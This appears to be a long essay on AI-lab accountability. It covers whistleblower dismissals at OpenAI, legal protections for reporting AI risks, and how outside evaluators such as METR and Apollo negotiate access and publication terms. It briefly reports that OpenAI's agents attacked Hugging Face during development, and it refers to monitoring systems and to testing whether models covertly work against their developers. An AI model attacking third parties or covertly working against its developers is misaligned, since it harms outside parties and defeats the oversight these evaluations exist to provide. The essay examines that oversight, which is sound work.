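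The researchers disagree somewhat about OpenAI's motives. Korbak believes the company dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni first wrote that the company had put commercial interests before safety. He later said part of him wished it had only been a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer.

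On 29 October twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman about the case. They asked what the three researchers had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They wanted answers by 13 November, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers" whom OpenAI had fired for sharing information with an outside group. That wording goes beyond the public evidence, and the researchers deny sharing anything confidential.

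The researchers feared, among other things, that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that all three researchers thought the terms fell short of Altman's earlier promise. One term directly affects staff who want to speak, because it bars Apollo Research, another of the assessors, from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

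Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, the dismissals could discourage other employees from criticising openly. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone in dispute with the company, but fear would be a natural reaction. Because OpenAI did not name the act it dismissed the three for, a cautious employee may avoid everything they were known for rather than just that act, including the parts that OpenAI says it encourages.

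### Criticism that laboratories tolerated

Before the dismissals, Korbak had posted on X that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Balesni had written, while working at OpenAI, that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. In their open letter, the three said that staff had been able to disagree openly and that OpenAI had encouraged them to consult independent safety organisations. They were protesting against the company in the letter, so they had little reason to exaggerate its former openness.

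In July 2026, Wang also signed a public letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. She put the number of signatories from leading AI companies at 1,386, which she guessed was 8–10% of all staff at the leading laboratories. Only thirteen people had signed the "Right to Warn" two years earlier. As Kuran's theory predicts, a large petition is safer for each signatory, because a company would find it hard to dismiss hundreds of people at once.

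Laboratories also have a selfish reason to tolerate critics. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies fear their staff will decide they work for "the bad guys", because the companies would then struggle to keep and recruit talented people. This fear protects a sought-after researcher more than a junior one who would be easy to replace.

An employee who criticises her company can keep her job but be ignored. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that account is correct, the company ignored the warning. Staff who expect the same response have less reason to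 speak, even if they do not fear punishment.

Nearly all these examples involve criticism of a company's decisions or of the industry's direction. Telling a colleague that his experiment is weak is less likely to embarrass the company in public, but the colleague may take it personally and may later help decide on the critic's promotion. OpenAI's research leaders described its internal debates as "often spirited and highly critical", but outsiders can't observe them.

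### Speaking on the way out

Many of the best-known critics spoke out as they left. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he posted that the company was investing too little in his team's work on controlling future AI systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, warned in a public resignation letter that the world was in peril, and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. The same week Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, announced her resignation in a New York Times essay criticising the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT.

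When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he warned that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. He told the Journal that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had been a turning point for him. His resignation drew attention from lawmakers and others outside the field, and the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI soon endorsed the idea of slowing down advanced research.

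Someone who gives up a well-paid job shows that her concern is serious, though not that it is correct. She no longer has to please a manager, but she may still need references, hold shares in the company or owe it confidentiality. A current employee has more to lose, but her knowledge is up to date, and she can argue with colleagues who may show her she is wrong.

Former employees are freer to speak than current ones, so the public gets a distorted picture of opinion inside a laboratory. Suppose 200 of a laboratory's 1,000 researchers think its safety work is poor, and in one year 20 of them leave and 180 stay. If half of those who leave and 5% of those who stay speak publicly, outsiders hear from ten former employees and nine current ones. More than half of the critics they hear from have left, although 90% of all the critics still work there.

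Outsiders might also conclude that only 19 people were unhappy, when 200 were. But those who left may be the most alarmed of the 200, and the 800 who think the safety work is good have little reason to say so publicly. Public criticism can so understate how many people are worried and overstate how worried most of them are. An anonymous survey of all the researchers would give a better picture than resignation letters.

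### What the law protects

The "Right to Warn" signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because they mainly cover illegal acts and many AI risks were still unregulated. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the European Union's AI Act now protect some reports about advanced AI. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025.

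| Law or bill | What the report must be about | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of its own rules | A breach of the AI Act | The employer or a public authority, and in some circumstances the public |
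| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, as introduced | A breach of federal law, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let foreigners acquire the technology | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or a manager |

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A model would have to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. An employee who reports such a risk needs reasonable cause for her belief, but does not have to be right. Developers may not use contracts to prevent these reports, so a non-disparagement clause could not lawfully stop one.

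The special protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other Californian workers can rely on an older law that protects reports of suspected lawbreaking. If a covered employee sues, she must show that her report contributed to her punishment. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A trial could reveal evidence about a dismissal that the public would otherwise never see.

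Under SB 53, the October researchers' internal warnings might be protected if the researchers had reasonable cause to believe that the danger met the Act's definition. Their conversations with Greenblatt probably would not be, because an outside researcher is not among the people who may receive a report. An employee who gives the same information to the Attorney General has much better protection. Officials may need such reports, since the California Attorney General's 2026 *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI alleges that the company refused to provide details of all its known incidents.

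The European rules are broader in that they let someone go public if she has already reported a breach to the authorities and they have not acted in time. She may also go public immediately if she reasonably believes that there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public, that the authorities would fail to act, or that she would face retaliation. The directive also covers contractors and former workers. But member states apply it through their own national laws, so it mainly helps people who work in Europe.

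Federal legislation could also weaken the Californian protections. Wiblin describes a leaked draft bill that he says Anthropic had been circulating. It would stop states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. SB 53 protects employees who report breaches of duties like these. If Congress removed the duties, employees would have fewer breaches to report, even if the whistleblower clauses stayed in place.

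None of these measures clearly protects an honest opinion about the quality of research. For example, an employee might think a colleague's study of a system for catching misbehaving agents is weak because he tested the system on only one model. If she tells him so in a meeting and her manager gives her a worse assignment as a result, these measures may not protect her, because she has reported neither a danger nor a crime.

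Her opinion could become part of a protected report if the company relied on the study. SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so she could report the company for publicly claiming that the system works when the evidence is too weak. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art, and a very poor evaluation might breach that duty. In both cases the law would protect her for reporting the breach, provided she had reasonable grounds to think there was one.

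There is a good argument for leaving ordinary scientific disagreements out of whistleblower law. Research managers have to assess their staff's judgement, and they could hardly do so if every criticism of a colleague's method gave the critic legal protection. But employers in California can usually dismiss people without giving a reason, so an employee who thinks a colleague's safety research is weak depends mostly on her managers' willingness to hear criticism.

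## Are outside evaluators free to report what they find?

An outside evaluator doesn't answer to a laboratory's managers, but it needs their permission to see anything that isn't public. A laboratory that dislikes an evaluator's report can refuse the evaluator access next time.

### What evaluators need to see

Until recently, evaluators usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its public launch. Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, explains why this is not enough in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It points out that a model can do serious harm while only the company's own staff are using it, and that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during development, so no test of a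 finished model could have prevented the attack.

To study such risks, evaluators need access to unreleased models, training records, monitoring logs and staff. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know this privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

Companies also have good reason to choose evaluators carefully, since one who works with several laboratories could carry secrets between them. METR, a Californian non-profit that has assessed most of the leading laboratories, sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within METR. According to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026), the policy covers METR's funding and relationships with laboratories as well as the companies' secrets.

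A reader may need to know a trade secret to judge a risk. For example, a company may claim that its monitoring software catches nearly every misbehaving agent, and an evaluator who finds a weakness in the software may be unable to explain it without revealing how the software works.

### From private tests to the *Frontier Risk Report*

METR did its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. It later told readers not to treat them as audits, because it had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the laboratories what it found, and nobody had formally agreed that its results would affect a launch. It also lacked the access for a proper evaluation. It could not train GPT-4 further to see what else the model might do, and it never tested the version that OpenAI released. People should not have been reassured by METR's testing, because METR could have found something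 alarming and been unable to say so.

By 2025, AI companies' own publications included findings from outside evaluators. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it reported assessors' findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents that accompany its models. It describes the assessors' work as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods, so evaluators could choose their tests. But OpenAI chose which results to include in its system cards. Some companies also required METR to submit some of its own reports for approval.

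Outside evaluators' access improved in 2025, when METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR (2025) lists three kinds of private evidence it received: existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees.

METR obtained better publication terms for its next big project. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored the models. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which confidential facts it could disclose. It then published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May 2026. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they saw a draft a week before publication. METR made small edits for accuracy and added some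 information in response to their comments.

METR acknowledged that these terms did not provide "robust accountability". Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave the project for any reason without METR telling the public. Companies could also have private information removed before publication. METR noted a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it said that some interesting supporting details had been removed without a note.

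METR acknowledged in the report that it depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this had influenced its decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, challenged relatively few redactions, and tried not to invite striking comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

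A careful evaluator with no relationships to protect would also cut a weak and irrelevant claim. Cutting it would bias the report only if METR applied a lower standard to flattering claims, and readers cannot check that without seeing what METR cut. METR stood by its conclusions. By disclosing the pressure, it gave readers a reason to treat the lack of comparisons between companies as METR's choice rather than a finding about the companies.

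Even an evaluator who cares only about the public can give in to this pressure. Suppose that publishing a minor criticism would do the public 1 unit of good, and that next year's assessment of the same company would do 20. If the criticism raises the chance of losing access by 10 percentage points, publishing it does 1 unit of good but loses an average of 2, so the evaluator would leave it out. A company that takes offence easily would then get milder reports than one that tolerates criticism.

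METR and Redwood Research described a similar motive in their August report on the Hugging Face attack. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing from OpenAI, and OpenAI redacted some private information. They said nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said their choices had been shaped by a worry about deterring other developers from inviting evaluators in after a serious incident. Their visit grew from a planned two days to six, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three trips, after pointing out gaps.

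### A critical review of Anthropic's evidence

In spring 2026 METR examined the section of Anthropic's February risk report on models that could automate research and development. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable model it had made, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by doing this. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace Anthropic's entry-level researchers. Most of the tests that could have shown this had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

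METR agreed with the conclusion but rejected the argument for it. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because there were no credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field in the months since its release.

Its objections to the survey are specific enough for readers to judge. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have chosen the same answer, so the survey could not show that the chance was very low.

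The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. According to its introduction, Anthropic would use the results to decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a higher danger level in the company's safety policy. The table with the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

Five of the 16 employees at first gave answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic asked them to clarify, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic checked the unwelcome answers more closely than the rest, much as Mahoney's reviewers found more errors in results they disliked. METR called this a minor issue. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, although it had read only summaries of the conversations.

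METR found a larger gap in the reasoning. A model might do all the engineering and experiments while people still chose the direction of research. Such a model would not fully replace the researchers, but it could greatly speed up AI development and so create some of the dangers Anthropic was worried about. Anthropic had also assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it, and admitted that it lacked the expertise in weapons and cybersecurity to investigate the question.

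METR updated its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) to account for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. The new version drops two complaints. The first, which METR had called a significant issue, was that one of the five employees had never directly answered the main question, so Anthropic should have reported that 15 participants put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. The second was that Anthropic had left the word "modest" out of its description of the improved tools, which slightly overstated the result.

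All the other criticisms remained. METR published both versions, recommended the original, and listed the deleted complaints in an appendix to the new one. Readers can therefore see that Anthropic's expected corrections concerned its description of the survey, not the survey's design.

Under its non-disclosure agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact sensitive information from this review or veto its publication. It received METR's list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and both final versions on 27 April. To its credit, Anthropic redacted nothing and let the review be published. But METR had agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, so the episode does not show that Anthropic would have allowed a review that called the risk high.

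### Blocking a report and softening it

A veto over a report and a right to soften it mislead readers in different ways. Suppose evaluators examine 100 models, of which 50 have a serious flaw. They find the flaw in 40 of those models, miss it in 10 and raise no false alarms, so they write 40 critical reports and 60 favourable ones.

| What companies do with the 40 critical reports | Favourable reports that readers see | Share of those models with a serious flaw |
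|---|---|---|
| Allow them all | 60 | 17% |
| Block them all | 60 | 17% |
| Have half of them softened until they read as favourable | 80 | 38% |

Blocking critical reports doesn't mislead someone who reads a single favourable one, but letting companies soften critical reports can mislead that reader badly. Blocking does mislead people who look at the whole collection, because they see 60 favourable reports and no critical ones. It wouldn't if they knew that all 100 reviews had taken place, because they could then treat each missing report as a sign of a flaw.

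It mattered that Anthropic let METR say publicly that a review was under way, because people would have noticed if Anthropic had used its veto and no review had appeared. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, by contrast, a company could have withdrawn without anyone outside knowing that it had taken part.

In practice the two powers are hard to separate, because an evaluator who fears a veto may soften her report to get it published, even if nobody asks her to.

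### The autumn negotiations

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside a laboratory with access close to an employee's. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

Two people familiar with the private talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over evaluators' publications. One of them said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that the sources' description did not fit all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it was not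 seeking approval over the full text of reports and would redact only confidential information.

Those replies still allow companies a good deal of control over what evaluators publish. Reuters saw a contract of a kind the laboratories already use, which can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. If a contract defines confidential information broadly, the company hardly needs a separate right to approve the text.

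The negotiators also discussed having laboratory employees watch evaluators at work and stopping embedded staff from working at two laboratories at once. Both measures would protect secrets, but employees may be less frank when a colleague is watching, and an evaluator who can work at only one laboratory will find it harder to leave.

Restrictive terms can leave the public with little of what evaluators find. That summer, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and they could not independently disclose the redactions. They said they expected more openness in future evaluations.

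### Anthropic's three levels

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that the company could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators would examine the private evidence and report their conclusions to the public.

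Six METR researchers have Anthropic computers and office space, and can use roughly the same internal systems as the company's risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic has encouraged employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

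METR is the only evaluator at the highest of three levels. The table compares them with OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo.

| Agreement | What the evaluator can examine | Company control over publication | What the evaluator can say about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lowest level (includes SecureBio) | A narrow question | Anthropic must approve the report | Subject to Anthropic's approval, like the rest of the report |
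| Anthropic, middle level | More information | Anthropic can only redact | The evaluator can challenge them publicly |
| Anthropic, highest level (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can see | Anthropic can only make narrowly defined redactions | METR can describe and dispute them without revealing the content |
| OpenAI with Apollo | Agreed claims about particular models and periods | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, and Apollo needs confirmation or independent proof of what staff say | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

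METR's terms are much stronger than those it accepted in the spring, when Anthropic could have vetoed its review. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. But Anthropic chose METR and set up the scheme voluntarily, while a bank cannot choose its regulator or dismiss the inspectors.

The lowest level works like a probation period. SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will then consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. It may be sensible to start cautiously with a new partner, but SecureBio has to criticise a company that is deciding whether to move it up a level. Anthropic could remove this pressure by agreeing in advance to move SecureBio up after a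 fixed number of reviews without a leak.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November, whose main terms thezvi quotes, give each of the four assessors a different task:

| Assessor | Task | Limits and publication |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
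| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards | A second study, of monitoring, depends on agreeing its scope |
| Transluce, a non-profit research group | Check the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally | Analyse models during training and help to fix problems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

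Apollo's redaction terms give it some protection. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It will also list questions it could not answer. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not just because the information is unfavourable. A company could still cite intellectual property when its actual concern was embarrassment, and Apollo might be unable to tell.

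The rule on what employees say is more restrictive. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation or Apollo finds its own proof, perhaps in monitoring records. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

OpenAI has a fair reason for wanting this. The engineer may be mistaken, or may have heard about the shutdown from someone else, and a public report would make her remark look like an established fact. But OpenAI is also the company being assessed, and it decides whether to confirm the remark and controls access to the records that could prove it.

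The engineer may not get to speak to Apollo. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest others. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if someone outside that group approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Employees with the most worrying information may be the least willing to let OpenAI know they want to share it, particularly after the October dismissals.

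### OpenAI's terms and Altman's pledge

In September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said the agreements gave assessors very narrow access, and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees could have told assessors what they were missing, she said, and the messages would have shown them what staff were telling one another.

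thezvi's main criticism is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments. METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour, including internal incidents, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, said that in his last week there he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, since Altman had already made his promise.

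OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to talk to other employees, and that it had a process for confirming what they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors would have "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

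Both descriptions can be accurate. An assessor can study one training run in great depth and still know much less about the company than an ordinary employee. But Altman did not promise depth on selected questions. Unless later agreements widen the scope, OpenAI will have broken the pledge. It may still have met its commitment under the White House Accord, which required independent evaluation without specifying how it should work.

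### Who pays the evaluators

Evaluators can also depend on a company for money. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warned that many assessors are so small that one client matters a great deal to them. Their staff may own shares in an AI company where they used to work, or hope to join one later. Koivula and Tlaie cited research on financial auditing that found such incentives bias results towards what managers want. The best-known example they gave is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud.

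On 18 September more than 100 researchers and practitioners published an open letter on these problems, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked AI companies not to own or govern their evaluators or do other significant business with them. They wanted evaluators to refuse any payment that depends on their findings and to keep full editorial control. They also asked companies to use several evaluators and let them report disagreements with one another or with employees.

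Banning payment for favourable findings would not remove the financial pressure on evaluators. Suppose a company pays an evaluator $2 million a year whatever it finds, but a harsh report would reduce the chance of renewal from 90% to 60%. Writing that report would cost the evaluator $600,000 on average.

On the same day as the letter, Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator: Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic said the work was too urgent to wait, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

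Under Anthropic's own criteria, published four weeks later, evaluators should not be financially dependent on the company they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but Faculty's evaluation team may not be. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, which Anthropic presented as useful experience in ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Under the open letter, Accenture would qualify only if it did no other significant business with Anthropic, so readers of Faculty's reports will need to know how much such business it does.

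METR does not accept payment for assessing risks, but it discloses on its website that companies give it access and free use of their models. It was to fund its work at Anthropic itself. According to AFP, critics such as David Sacks, the former White House adviser, still doubt METR's independence because it has links to people who work for or invest in Anthropic. METR says that neither AI companies nor their executives fund it. Both claims may be true, since a friend or donor can influence an evaluator without paying for a particular report.

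Koivula and Tlaie favoured an industry fund, so no single company would pay its own assessor. A fund would have helped less with the pressures METR described in the *Frontier Risk Report*, because METR was worried about losing access rather than fees. Evaluators would be safer from both losses if an independent body assigned them to companies and the law required the companies to give them access.

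### Do evaluations mainly serve the companies?

Some critics think that evaluations benefit AI companies more than the public. A company gets expert help in finding faults, often in a private report, and can tell customers and governments that independent experts have examined its models. It also chooses the experts and limits what they examine. The White House Accord strengthened this suspicion, because companies promised voluntary evaluations at a meeting that signalled that the government would not regulate the industry for now.

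An honest evaluator with complete freedom to publish could still give false reassurance, because the science of evaluation is weak. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from results beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said that researchers had not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

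Evaluators accept part of this criticism. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that the scheme may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. METR called its *Frontier Risk Report* a pilot and asked for clearer standards on what companies must disclose.

People disagree about whether outside evaluations are worth doing now. One objection is that evaluations rely on regulations that do not exist. A commenter on *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replied that some regulations do exist, and that evaluators often helped get them passed and taken seriously. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, sets out when companies need independent assessments.

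The evaluators can make a better case from the history of METR's contracts. Its early agreements barred it from publishing anything without permission, but by October 2026 Anthropic had given up its veto. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate that spring, and six months later Anthropic gave it more access than it gave any other evaluator, so laboratories do not always punish criticism.

But the evidence is limited, because METR had agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, and by October the Hugging Face attack had made it embarrassing for a laboratory to turn evaluators away. A harder test would come if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, published that conclusion over the company's objections, and still had its office the following year.

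### How to read an evaluator's report

The section on process, often an appendix, is the best place to start, because it shows how much weight the conclusions can bear. A reader should look for answers to these questions:

- **Could the company have stopped the report or left the project quietly?** If so, the absence of critical reports on other companies is poor evidence that they are safe.
- **What did the evaluator ask for and not receive?** A list of refused documents and interviews is more useful than a general statement that access was good.
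- **What changed after the company read the draft?** A corrected number is reassuring, but a change of tone or emphasis needs an explanation. The original version is better still.
- **Could the evaluator disclose and dispute redactions?** If it could not, a report without visible gaps may still have lost important evidence.
- **Does the conclusion rest on the company's evidence or the evaluator's own?** METR's agreement with Anthropic depended on outside evidence, so quoting only the agreement would make Anthropic's report look stronger than METR thought it was.
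- **Who chose and paid the evaluator, and what other business do they do together?** An answer that covers only the fee for this report is incomplete.
- **Which models, dates and risks did the evaluator examine?** A company may use a careful study of one training run to suggest that all its models are safe, including some the evaluator never saw.

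## When may a researcher soften or withhold a judgement?

An evaluator who agrees to protect a company's secrets limits what she can report, and few people would call her dishonest for keeping her word. Researchers also hold back out of kindness or loyalty, or because they hope to change a laboratory from the inside. Whether those reasons are good enough depends on how much harm a softened or missing judgement does.

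### The case for candour

Most people who use an assessment cannot check it. *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* (Figdor, 2023) summarises the philosopher Stephen John's account of how such people still learn from experts. They accept that scientific standards are good enough to guide their own beliefs, and they assume that scientists normally assert only what meets those standards. An assessor who softens her verdict takes advantage of that assumption.

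Some philosophers think misleading someone with a true statement is less serious than lying, because the listener is partly responsible for drawing the wrong conclusion. John (2018), in *Scientific deceit*, replies that this makes sense only if the listener could reasonably be expected to notice that the statement is misleading. If he is right, a review softened in this way should mislead lay readers more than experts. Researchers could test this by planting a flaw in a paper and giving both groups either a candid review or a softened one. If the softened review misled lay readers no more than the candid one, this argument for candour would be much weaker.

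Shading assessments also wastes money and effort. Suppose a funder can afford one of two equally expensive projects, and an assessor privately gives them a 40% and a 20% chance of success. If she shades her reports until the weaker project looks better, the funder spends the same money on a project half as likely to succeed. Funders could measure the damage by collecting signed and anonymous assessments of the same proposals and comparing how well each set predicted the results.

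An assessor who misleads others may come to mislead herself. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in *If we can't lie to others, we will lie to ourselves* (2016) that many apparent biases come from a strong desire to look good combined with a limited ability to lie. People who can't lie convincingly find it easier to believe what they're saying.

A 1950s experiment gives some support to this idea. According to Nautilus' *Why You’re Biased About Being Biased*, students spent an hour on dull tasks such as turning square pegs, and experimenters then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell someone else that the work was interesting. Afterwards, the students who had received $1 were more likely to describe the work as engaging. The usual explanation is that $20 was enough reason to lie, while students paid $1 had to justify the lie to themselves. An article from Brandeis University calls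 such self-justification more dangerous than a conscious lie, because people don't notice they are doing it.

If assessors behave like those students, a researcher who softens one review to save her job may remember what she really thought, while one who softens dozens out of politeness may forget. Conference organisers could test this by asking reviewers for sealed private scores before they write their reviews and again some months later. Christiano's argument also gives a reason to let researchers decline to comment. Someone who must give an opinion on her employer's work, and cannot lie well, is under pressure to believe the convenient answer, and letting her decline reduces that pressure.

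### Must a scientist believe her own conclusion?

In *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, Dang and Bright (2021) defend authors who publish claims they doubt. They imagine a scientist, Zahra, who carefully tests a new hypothesis and publishes a paper advocating it, although most existing research points the other way and she isn't convinced herself. Later work proves the hypothesis wrong, but Dang and Bright think she behaved exactly as a scientist should.

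One historical example is the physicist William Henry Bragg, who argued in print from 1907 that X-rays were made of paired particles. Charles Barkla's experiments suggested waves. In 1910 Bragg wrote privately that his theory was only the best model available and that he had "no right to claim more". An experiment in 1912 refuted it, but his dispute with Barkla led physicists to discover that the energy of X-rays depends on how they are produced. The two men, who both won Nobel prizes, had been using X-rays of different energies.

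Dang and Bright argue that the rules for publishing must allow whatever science needs to progress. Science needs people to publish competing theories, most of which will be false, so the rules cannot require truth. Anyone who knows how often new findings fail has reason to doubt her own, so the rules cannot require that the evidence as a whole support a claim. They also cannot require authors to believe their conclusions, because then only ignorant or arrogant scientists could publish. Dang and Bright suggest instead that an author should publish only conclusions she would be justified in believing if she knew only her own properly conducted study and the literature her field expects her to consult.

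Authors could avoid the problem by writing that their data suggest a conclusion. Dang and Bright accept this, but say they are concerned with which claims deserve further tests, however authors word them.

Their argument protects authors much more than assessors. In the example, Zahra's reviewers doubted her hypothesis but sincerely thought she had followed the best methods in her field. If they had praised methods they thought were faulty, readers could no longer have taken publication as a sign of careful work. Dang and Bright also hold statements meant for policy-makers to a different standard. A critic could still use their argument to justify publishing an objection she only half believes, as something worth testing, but not to justify a review score, because organisers treat a score as her judgement of the paper.

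### Can impure motives help a field?

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, showed that a field can do worse when all its members choose the most promising approach. He imagined chemists with two methods of finding a molecule's structure. If they all sensibly choose the more promising method, but only the other one works, they never find the structure.

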